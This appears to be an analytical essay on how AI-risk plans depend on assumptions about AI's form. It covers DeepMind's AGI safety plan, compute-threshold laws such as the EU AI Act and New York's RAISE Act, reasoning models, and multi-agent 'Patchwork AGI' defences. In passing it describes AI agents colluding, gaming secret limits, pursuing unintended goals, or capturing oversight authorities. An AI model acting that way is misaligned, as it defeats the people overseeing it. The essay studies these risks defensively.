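# Strategy for AI Risk When Advanced AI Takes an Unexpected Form

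## What plans for AI risk assume about the AI

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm if people use it as a weapon, if it pursues aims its developers never intended, or if many systems and companies acting together bring about something that none of them chose. Companies, governments and researchers are already planning for these risks, although the AI that worries them most does not exist yet. They therefore have to guess its *form*, meaning how it will learn, what computing it will need, whether it will be one system or many, who will build it, and what it will change first.

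The guess about an AI's form matters because few precautions work for every form. Obligations on operators of enormous data centres won't cover an AI that needs only a small one. Testing a single system before its release won't reveal a danger that appears when thousands of systems interact. Even so, planners commonly assume that the AI will be much like those already on sale, and they have reasons for doing so.

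### Terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. Karnofsky (2016) gave the term roughly this meaning in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for a grantmaker (now called Coefficient Giving) that was about to make AI risk a priority. The term specifies the effect on society but not the kind of AI that produces it. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is a narrower term for AI that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people do, about as well as people or better. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), terms like AGI lead people to focus their concern on systems that are human-like or very general, even though AI could transform society without being either.

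A *paradigm* is a general method of building AI. In the current paradigm, developers train a large neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, to predict text that people have written. They refine it with further training and then stop changing its parameters. The result is a *language model*, which can follow instructions, reason and use tools. It becomes an *agent* when it works on a task over many steps, taking actions such as running programs or sending messages.

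*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Inference compute* is what the finished model uses each time it runs.

A *modest precaution* sacrifices little money, speed or freedom. Examples include a duty to report accidents and a government office able to test models. A *hard trade-off* gains safety by giving up a substantial amount of something else people value, such as years of medical progress or the liberty to build and publish software. If planners guess wrong about the form advanced AI will take, a modest precaution wastes little, but a hard trade-off leaves people poorer or less free without making them safer.

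### Why planners picture a familiar AI

Many actions meant to reduce AI risk would help in some futures and do harm in others. For example, a careful AI company should slow down if the main danger is the AI itself, but should perhaps hurry if the main danger is that a reckless rival builds it first. To make progress on such strategic questions, Karnofsky proposed *nearcasting* in 2022, which means answering them as if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. One version also assumes that it arrives soon, through methods like those AI companies already use. The name is modeled on "nowcasting", which means estimating who would win an election if it were held today, an easier task than predicting the result of the real one.

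A concrete scenario is useful partly because it gives planners something to correct. Once they know what they would do if AI arrived in a familiar world, they can ask which differences would change their plans. Karnofsky also argued that preparation matters most in the familiar scenarios, because the sooner transformative AI arrives, the less the world will have changed and the less time anyone will have to react. People who repeat the exercise every few years can also see how their recommendations change. This gives them some feedback in a field that has very little, though Karnofsky did not call it good feedback.

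He acknowledged that people may be quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that most trustworthy knowledge came from observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look silly in places later on. But he thought the objection to such reasoning was overdone, partly because earlier futurists rarely attached probabilities to their predictions. He compared the task to predicting climate, since one can predict that the planet will warm over several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month. The skill lies in telling which features of a scenario are predictable in this way.

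Karnofsky's own nearcast makes many specific assumptions. A fictional company, Magma, has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. It trains models by trial and error on a wide range of tasks, with people approving or disapproving of the results, and it can hold a system back for six to 24 months without a less careful competitor releasing a similar one. Karnofsky thought it was probably wrong to assume that the world would have barely changed a year before transformative AI, because he expected a less abrupt transition.

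This argument depends mostly on the assumption that AI built soon will take a familiar form, which is a safer assumption for some features of form than for others. A new way of training networks needs new science, new skills and often new equipment, but the number of copies of a model running at once, or the set of people with access to it, can change in months without new science. A nearcast is therefore a more reliable guide to how an AI will learn than to how people will arrange and use it.

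### Google DeepMind's plan of 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AGI. It is a useful example because it states its assumptions and defends them over about twenty pages. The paper focuses on misuse, where a person directs the AI to do harm, and misalignment, where the AI knowingly does harm its developer did not intend. It leaves out accidents and "structural" harms, for which no single person or system is at fault.

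They also consider only foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular uses. Within these, they consider only abilities that come from gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its errors. The AI they consider matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI as defined above.

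The summary at the front lists four assumptions. One is that there is no human ceiling, meaning that nothing fundamental in the present paradigm will stop AI at human level. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, and the plan reports finding no principled argument that progress should stop at human level. Since people struggle to check the work of a system more capable than they are, the plan uses AI to help oversee AI. For instance, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. If the assumption holds, AI will become harder to supervise but also more able to help with supervision, though the reliability of the AI that helps is itself in question.

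Shah and colleagues are very unsure when powerful AI will arrive but find 2030 plausible, so they want "anytime" measures, which developers can add to today's training process at short notice. They therefore leave slower research, including mathematical theories of agents and formal methods for checking software, out of the main plan, though they would like to see it pursued as a longer-term bet. If AGI turns out to be decades away, leaving this research out will look like a mistake, but it can be corrected.

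The acceleration assumption is that AI may take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement. Here the authors borrow a model from economics. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and I for the research effort that goes into it:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds progress, β measures how much harder new ideas become as the easy ones run out, and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers c, then effort grows in step with efficiency, I = cA, and the equation becomes

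dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

When the ratio λ/β is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. For computer chess, which has the best data, the estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields, including computer vision, the median estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model overstates the case for an explosion by ignoring the computing that experiments need, and understates it by holding hardware fixed. Shah and colleagues conclude only that they should be ready for an explosion. That means using AI to speed up safety research too, because people may have very little calendar time. They defer the question of how to do this if AI helps capabilities research more than safety research, because the answer depends on what AI is good at by then.

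Approximate continuity is the most important of the four assumptions. It holds that general ability will rise fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort rise. Smoothness is measured against these inputs rather than calendar time, so if automated researchers multiply the effort tenfold in a month, ability may shoot up in that month without breaking the assumption. The assumption also allows isolated surprises, provided they are modest and confined to narrow skills. In one study, researchers extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute could predict scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points, which is not a tight margin. A search through the history of other technologies suggested that large jumps are uncommon.

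Assuming continuity lets the authors test their measures on today's models, expect to catch flaws as capabilities grow, and put off dealing with superintelligence altogether. They also report a weakness in this approach. If outsiders discovered a cheap technique that made already released models much more capable, users everywhere would suddenly have access to capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

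### What follows if an assumption fails

The full discussion puts a fifth assumption before the other four, which is that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. Shah and colleagues define the paradigm broadly to include scaling computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into abilities, and algorithms that make this process more efficient. Agents and tools are also part of the paradigm. Systems that hardly learn at all and digital copies of human minds are their examples of what falls outside it.

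They consider two ways they could be wrong. Progress might stall before AI becomes dangerous. Much of the research would then lose its relevance, but the plan would "fail relatively gracefully" because there would be less to defend against. Or a new paradigm might replace the current one. Many of the measures would then no longer be appropriate, and they say they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. The assumptions are not independent, because a new paradigm would also cast doubt on continuity. Smooth progress in the past is a poor guide to a new method with its own rate of improvement.

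They think the present methods are unlikely to be replaced. Huge amounts of money and skill have gone into these methods, and the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Their success also draws investment away from alternatives, and the authors know of no rival that comes close. They concede that the argument is not decisive and that the rising cost of training gives people a motive to look for something cheaper.

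Some of these errors are more harmful than others. Planners will have wasted some effort if AI stops at human level, arrives late or stalls, but they will lack defences if its capabilities jump or its paradigm changes. The authors think a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring some major problem that they had not foreseen.

The plans also rest on two premises outside the list, and either could prove false even if the paradigm does not change. Blocking misuse depends on dangerous abilities arising from the centralized development of frontier models, the most capable of their day. If an ability came instead from many components working together, each easy to rebuild, a safeguard on one component would achieve little, since an attacker could make an unguarded copy. An extreme case would be Patchwork AGI, in which general ability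 arises from many cooperating agents and no agent has it alone. The other premise concerns goal drift, a change in what a model pursues caused by powerful reasoning or learning while it is in use. The authors set this risk aside because they judged that the models of 2025 did not reason or learn powerfully enough in use to cause it.

### How expectations about form have varied

Researchers have changed their minds several times about what form AI should take. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) recounts that many early programs searched through chains of logical steps, a method that broke down as problems grew. With five axioms and one rule of inference, a program can find a five-line proof by trying all 3,125 combinations, but a 50-line proof would require trying about 9 × 10^34. The 1980s brought expert systems, which drew conclusions from facts that programmers gathered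 from specialists and coded by hand. In the 1990s, researchers turned to techniques such as neural networks, which learn from examples.

Each change would have upset a safety plan made before it. In 1985 a planner could reasonably have asked engineers to inspect the rules of a dangerous expert system, because people had written them all. Nobody writes the rules of a neural network, and Shah and colleagues say that research on reading them is still at an early stage.

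Bostrom's book also lists paths to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide from 2014, summarizes five: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in detail and running a model of it on a computer), improved biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organizations. According to this summary, having several paths made it more likely that one of them would lead to superintelligence.

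The same year, Bostrom gave a different list of five paths in an article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Programmers might imitate the principles of the brain, work from pure mathematics, rely on brute computing force such as simulated evolution, or copy a particular brain. Alternatively, people might first improve their own intelligence. He wrote that nobody knew which path would arrive first. He preferred mathematics to brute force because it would make programmers understand what they were building. Language models fit none of the five neatly. Their neural networks are inspired by the brain, and they rely on computing power in place of insight, but much of their ability comes from an enormous body of human writing, which appears on neither of Bostrom's lists.

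Other experts did not clearly foresee the form advanced AI would take either. A poll in 2012 and 2013 asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI and allowed several answers. According to the results on the website of PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 47.9 per cent chose cognitive science, 39.6 per cent chose artificial neural networks, and 32.5 per cent chose methods that were then completely unknown. Only 170 of the 549 people approached replied, and answers could differ greatly between groups. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that 46 per cent of participants at AGI conferences chose whole brain emulation, while none of the most-cited AI researchers did.

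The range is still wide for the period after AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes four routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence. It sets AGI at the level of a median person, while superintelligence outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

- Scaling continues what developers already do. Hardware per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies to roughly tenfold growth a year in effective compute. How much ability this buys is unclear.
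- A new algorithmic paradigm could save data or energy or remove a basic limit of present networks. The authors consider its effects nearly impossible to predict.
- Many AGI agents could form a collective far abler than its members, by design or through something like a market. The dynamics of such groups are poorly understood.
- Recursive improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, could explode or peter out. No precedent exists to fit a forecast to.

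Several of these could happen at once and reinforce each other. The 2025 plan by Shah and colleagues, which shares three authors with this work, covers them very unevenly. It was written with scaling in mind. It covers recursive improvement in part, since it includes AI that does research much as people do but excludes AI that edits its own parameters. Collectives of agents fit poorly with its premise about centralized development and produce many of the structural harms that it leaves aside. A new paradigm would require planners to start over.

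Depending on how broadly a paradigm is defined, even a small change within it can undermine a plan's other assumptions. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's methods fall short of AGI, but they count the missing pieces as evolutions of the present paradigm. One of these is continual learning, in which a model goes on learning while in use. If continual learning arrived, the assumption that the present paradigm continues would still hold by their definition, but the decision to set goal drift aside might well no longer be justified.

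### Three questions for each case

When AI takes an unexpected form, asking **which assumption fails** is therefore a more useful test of whether a plan still holds than asking whether the paradigm has changed, which is too coarse. It helps to state the assumption as narrowly as possible. "Dangerous abilities appear first in a few companies' largest models" is specific enough to check, unlike "AI will go on much as before."

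When a plan's assumption about AI turns out to be wrong, often only some of its precautions fail. If general ability were spread over many easily copied agents, restrictions on access to any one model would lose most of their effect. Fixing security holes in the software that runs power grids and hospitals would still help, because no kind of AI can exploit a hole that has been closed.

Planners can monitor some assumptions for early signs of failure, while there is still time to change course. Shah and colleagues recommend tracking how well models learn new skills while in use, so that goal drift does not come as a surprise. A successor to language models would be harder to detect early. Genewein and colleagues warn that people may recognise a new paradigm only at sufficient scale, and that reaching this scale takes considerable extra work and investment, possibly with tools unsuited to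 the new paradigm.

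## Reasoning models and laws based on training compute

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States assumed that models trained with more computing power would be more capable, and that training compute would therefore identify the models worth regulating. This assumption began to fail almost as soon as it became law. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Six weeks later OpenAI announced o1, a *reasoning model*, which is a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's charts showed that o1's scores on a difficult mathematics test rose with extra training, and also when the finished model computed for longer on each question.

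The arrival of reasoning models was not a change of paradigm by the broad definition that Shah and colleagues use, since developers were still training large networks and scaling up computation. But it did disprove the narrower assumption that one can tell roughly how capable a model is from its training compute.

### What the thresholds count

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a developer. Lawmakers had good reasons to choose this measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points out that training compute has tended to rise with a model's abilities and that developers can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Training compute also tracks cost, so the duties fall on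 developers who can afford them.

| Law | Threshold | Computing that counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Everything that adds to the model's capabilities before release, with some exceptions | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Computing used to train the model | Rescinded |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The original training run and later training or fine-tuning | Enacted in 2025 |
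| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the EU threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it poses to society as a whole, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Providers may contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. EU legislators amended the Act in May 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but enforcement for general-purpose models still began that August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

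An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out the detailed European rules for counting training compute. If a developer privately generates 100 samples of text for training and keeps the best ten, the Commission expects the developer to count the compute used to generate all 100. Developers may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores another model's answers. In *distillation*, where a developer trains one model to imitate another (the parent), they may also leave out the training of the parent model.

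The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly includes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward that developers use to make models reason. California's threshold works in much the same way, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes. None of the thresholds in these laws includes the computing that a finished model uses to answer its users.

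### A model below the line

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10^11 parameters on 8 × 10^12 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. For large language models of the usual design, the Commission's guidelines offer this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations come from running the model, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The other four come from calculating how to adjust the parameters. The total here is 6 × 10^11 × 8 × 10^12, or 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under half the EU threshold.

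Once the model is in use, nobody adjusts its parameters, so each token takes only about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. An answer of 100,000 tokens, most of them reasoning that the user may never see, takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP. A billion such answers take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold and about four times the training compute, but none of this counts towards the model's total. If the developer had privately generated the same billion answers as training material for another model, all of that compute would have counted towards the other model's total.

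The grand total measures how much people use the model, not how capable it is. A weak but popular chatbot could reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP on short answers alone. Capability depends on how long the model works on each question. If the example model would otherwise have written 1,000 tokens, then 100,000 is a hundredfold increase. Research by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, suggests that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in *pre-training*, the initial text-prediction phase. By that estimate, the example model would perform like one trained with between 4 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It would match models well over the EU line, and perhaps over the American one, but only on problems where long reasoning helps and only if it can make use of so many tokens.

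### Extra computing when people use the model

The philosopher Toby Ord worked out what this would mean for policy in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay published in February 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, published a revised version that October, titled *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Like the original, it starts from reports that larger pre-training runs had brought disappointing gains, perhaps because developers were running out of good text. Companies were turning to inference compute instead, and Ord argued that the consequences depend on whether they use it at *deployment*, to answer users, or during training, to make a better model.

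Extra computing at deployment makes an AI expensive to use, because the developer pays for it on every task but pays for training only once. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord imagined a human-level system that might have cost a dollar an hour to run and instead costs $10,000. Few employers would replace anyone with it. Developers could also run fewer copies, since the same chips can do only 1 per cent as many tasks if each task takes a hundred times as much computing. Researchers could then study the first human-level systems, and politicians could watch demonstrations of them, before they had much effect on society. Ord expected the price to fall, and AI would spread through the economy as it did, instead of arriving all at once when a training run finished.

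High running costs also make a copy of a model less valuable. Anyone who has a model's *weights*, its trained parameters, can run it on their own computers. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which may be most of the total cost at commercial scale. Anyone who downloads an *open-weight* model, whose developer has made the weights public, also has to pay for inference. If the model needs enormous inference compute to do well, it is less useful to the people who download it and less dangerous in most of their hands.

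In October Ord added an exception. Someone who wants help with a biological or chemical weapon may need good answers to only a few questions. They don't have to run the model at scale, so they can let it compute for a very long time on each question. By Ord's calculation, someone with a single question could have a model write trillions of tokens before using nearly as much compute as its training did. Present models could not make good use of that many tokens, but the exception also applies to smaller increases. It may matter more than the general rule for severe misuse, because a single success is enough to cause the harm.

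Ord's example for thresholds was a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 because it uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The February essay gives a rule of thumb for such figures, that increasing inference compute by one order of magnitude is equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude. A 10,000-fold increase in inference is therefore equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude of pre-training, which takes 10^24 to 10^26.8, or roughly 10^27. Companies can also spread inference over many ordinary data centres, while training benefits from having the chips in one place. Governments that monitor only the largest sites, or that rely on chip export controls, would therefore miss more of the relevant compute.

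### Extra computing inside training

A company can instead have a reasoning model write proofs and programs, then train its next model on the ones that pass a correctness check. If the company does this once, it gets the high-quality data that pre-training lacked, and training-compute thresholds work much as before.

Repeating the process could have larger effects. Google DeepMind did so in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Its network began with random parameters. DeepMind had two copies play 25,000 games, each searching through possible moves to play better than the network could alone. It then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with the search, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it reached an estimated rating of 5,185, while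 the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s.

Without any search, the final network still had a rating of 3,055, which is professional strength. Repeated training had therefore built considerable ability into the weights, though play far beyond human level still took extra computing at every move. Ord thought that language models might improve in the same way but stressed that this was unclear. Most human tasks lack the definite winner that a game of Go has, and by October 2025 no company had visibly succeeded with the method.

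If it worked, several effects of deployment computing would reverse. The ability would be in the weights, so stealing them or releasing them openly would matter at least as much as before. The first human-level systems could be cheap from the start and arrive suddenly.

The computing would count towards the thresholds, but the duties might take effect too late. Ord notes that the EU threshold triggers oversight only when a company puts a model on the European market, so a company could make its private models much more capable without anyone outside knowing. New York's law partly closes this gap. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Ord would also have companies disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them.

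### Thresholds as a first filter

Ord's conclusions about thresholds became milder between February and October. In the February essay, Ord warned that inference at deployment would "derail" regulation by training compute, and used the word "breaking" in a heading to describe the effect on the strategy. In October, Ord wrote that it would "complicate" the strategy and could "potentially undermine" it. Ord also concluded in February that open-weight models and securing weights would be less important, but in October that they would be only "somewhat" less important.

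The October report also gives reasons to keep thresholds. Models trained with a lot of computing also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable models will probably still be above the thresholds. Most ways of using extra inference stop helping at some point, and getting past that point takes research. But that limit has risen quickly. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

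Erben and colleagues defend thresholds on similar grounds but accept that reasoning models have weakened the link between training compute and ability. They would use a threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models for regulators to examine closely, and would not treat any fixed number as a measure of danger. They know of no other measure that works as well before a model's release. The Commission takes much the same view. It calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

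Events so far fit the October version better. Training runs kept growing, and the largest probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. Much of the added compute also went into the kind of training that the laws do count. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, roughly 10^26 FLOP. Thresholds can therefore still identify the leading companies, but they are worse at ruling out danger from models below them.

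A filter like this also needs regular adjustment. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice had assumed that only about five to 15 providers would face these duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Raising the threshold would shorten the list again, but more models with long reasoning would then fall below it. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the example model would have used about a twentieth of that amount.

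### Other ways to decide whom the law covers

European politicians have mostly argued about how many models should be on the list. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would include a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. In early 2026 it made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that by April the Commission had still not committed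 to an update, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

American states have added thresholds based on the developer to those based on the model. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Mondaq's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Spending is a poor long-term measure because computing gets cheaper, so the same training run may fall below the threshold a few years later. Spending is also hard for outsiders to check. The distillation rule did address a gap, since a small model distilled from a large one can gain much of its ability.

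New York dropped these tests before the law took effect. The heaviest duties now fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Regulators can easily check revenue, and the test spares small firms. But it also exempts a well-funded start-up with nothing yet to sell, however capable its models are. The revenue test applies only to developers that have already passed 10^26 FLOP, so it reduces the number of companies with heavy duties without covering any models trained with less compute.

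Some companies that decide how long a model reasons have no duties under the New York law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that firms are not frontier developers if they only use, host or build on other developers' models. Such a firm could run a model for a thousand times longer than its developer tested and would not have to report it.

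Regulators could test directly what models can do. Ord suggests relying more on such tests, with testers allowing models large amounts of inference compute. The AI Act leaves room for this, but SB 53 does not. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on several criteria. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists them. Tests measure what regulators care about, but their results depend on how much computing the testers can afford, and a model that fails to do something dangerous in an hour may manage it in a week. Testers also need a finished model. Somebody has to decide which of many thousands to test, and training compute is still the cheapest way to make that first selection.

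Ord also considered a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to reason at length. This would cover the example model, but it would make the law more complicated and its boundary less clear. As more developers routinely train their models to reason, it would also come closer to being a 10^24 FLOP threshold for all models. Adding deployment computing to the total would be harder still. According to the February essay, the law would then have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself, and no developer could know the total in advance.

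A study for the European Commission's research centre proposes counting users instead of training compute, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. That would help with harms that grow as more people use a model, however much compute it took to build. But regulators would learn the number of users only after release, and they would miss a dangerous model with only a dozen users.

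## General ability spread across many AI agents

Training compute, revenue and user numbers each describe a single model or company. A regulator who relies on them could overlook an AI whose abilities come from many agents that are unremarkable on their own and belong to many companies. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI may first appear in this way, as a "Patchwork AGI". They consider this plausible enough to prepare for, but don't claim that a patchwork will come first. All five authors work at Google DeepMind, whose plan for AGI assumes that dangerous abilities arise from centralized development.

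### How a patchwork could form

The hypothesis starts from the observation that AI skills are uneven. A model may solve a hard scientific problem but fail at an easy task. Developers make skills more uneven when they write *scaffolding*, the software that gives an agent its tools and working procedures, because scaffolding for one field often makes an agent worse at others.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A takes the request and divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends using the figures and the news. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. The example explains the mechanism better than it supports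 the forecast, since a single agent with a search tool and a code interpreter can now do the whole job.

To work together, agents from different companies need a standard way to find and instruct one another. In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to data and tools, and Google followed with its Agent2Agent protocol in 2025. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents themselves.

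Price also makes a patchwork more likely. The strongest model costs more than most tasks are worth, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This leaves a market for cheap specialist models, and for programs that send each task to a suitable one. If a network of these models and programs came to cover enough kinds of work, it would amount to a Patchwork AGI.

A group of AI agents might develop general ability gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator, an agent that divides and assigns work. The group might not need an orchestrator if agents can buy skills from each other directly. People could also be part of the system. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a Patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks.

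### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presented an older version of the idea that was meant to be reassuring. It disputed the common assumption that very capable AI would be a single agent with its own goals. Companies were already selling AI as services, such as translation and image recognition, and a service performs a limited task and then stops. A translation system might know more history and chemistry than any person but use that knowledge only to translate.

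Drexler called the full range of such services *Comprehensive AI Services*. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new ones. AI research is a collection of tasks, so services could take it over piece by piece and improve AI without any system rewriting itself. Agents would be one kind of product among many. Drexler meant this both as a description of where AI was going and as advice. Developers can test a stable product before they release it, and competing services can check each other's work. He also warned that services could help bad actors, and that researchers needed to study when a combination of services might start to behave like an agent.

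*Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019) accepts much of the forecast, including that AI services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But it questions whether services would be safer, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

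Ngo also worried about the service that coordinates the others. To combine services for unfamiliar tasks, it would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Companies would also have reason to remove people from decisions. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company gains nothing by keeping a person in that role, and it may end up run by a system told to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

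### What tests of single models miss

Suppose the task in the example were to design a weapon rather than produce a financial report. Each developer could test its own agent, find that it cannot do the task, and truthfully report that it is safe. All four models might also fall below every compute threshold. The ability would appear only when somebody connected them, perhaps months after the last model's release. Laws that require testing when a model is released would not require a new test at that point.

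Testers could try groups of agents instead, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. A market of 1,000 agents contains more than 41 billion possible groups of four.

Tomašev and colleagues would therefore monitor the network. The basic sign of a Patchwork AGI would be groups of agents routinely solving problems that no member can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They could also map which agents work together and look for an "intelligence core", a stable cluster that exchanges large amounts of information. This would be difficult because people can copy or delete agents, and agents can act through proxies. A Patchwork AGI may also emerge gradually, so monitors would need to follow trends as well as set thresholds.

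### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in a virtual market partly closed off from the outside world, with four layers of protection.

**Market design** comes first. Agents would reach outside data only through approved connections, and a person would confirm payments or other actions with real consequences. Every agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and its decisions would go into a log that nobody can alter. It would pay a deposit before taking on risky work and lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading in some conditions, such as when transactions between agents suddenly surged. The market could also charge agents for harm to others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with text that is 95 per cent redundant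 with existing entries, because this makes searching slower and less accurate.

These rules make the market slower and less open. The market's value comes from its effects on the real world, but every channel that allows those effects could also let something dangerous out. Human approval delays each transaction, and people could not keep up with agents trading at full speed. Safety checks also take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay more for certified agents, but admit that certifiers can't always estimate the risks of complex tasks in advance.

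The second layer is **the safety of each agent**. Before an agent entered the market, its developer would have to show that it resists manipulation and that authorised overseers can stop it. Overseers would also need to trace and halt any tasks it had passed to other agents. Each agent would run inside its own restricted environment, and its developer would have to renew its certificate as tests improved. A small developer might find this too expensive, and even a large one would have to wait for approval before selling an agent.

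**Monitoring** would catch what the rules fail to prevent. Independent investigators would watch for collusion and concentrations of power, and specialists would attack groups of agents to find weaknesses. Some limits would have to be secret, because agents would learn to stay just below any known limit. But the secrecy would also keep honest participants from knowing what might get them suspended.

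**Regulation** acts on the market from outside. Courts could hold a group of agents liable as a unit, much as they hold a company responsible for what its employees do together. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents, and governments would limit how much computing any one group could accumulate. These measures require a central authority, and whoever captured it could switch off the safeguards or use them as a weapon. Tomašev and colleagues say the Patchwork AGI itself could be the one to capture it.

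### Whether the layers add up

They say the four layers would be robust enough if their failures were "largely uncorrelated". A simple calculation shows how much depends on this condition. Let p be the chance that a layer fails to stop a dangerous event, n the number of layers, and s the chance of a shared weakness that defeats all of them at once. The chance that nothing stops the event is

s + (1 − s) · pⁿ

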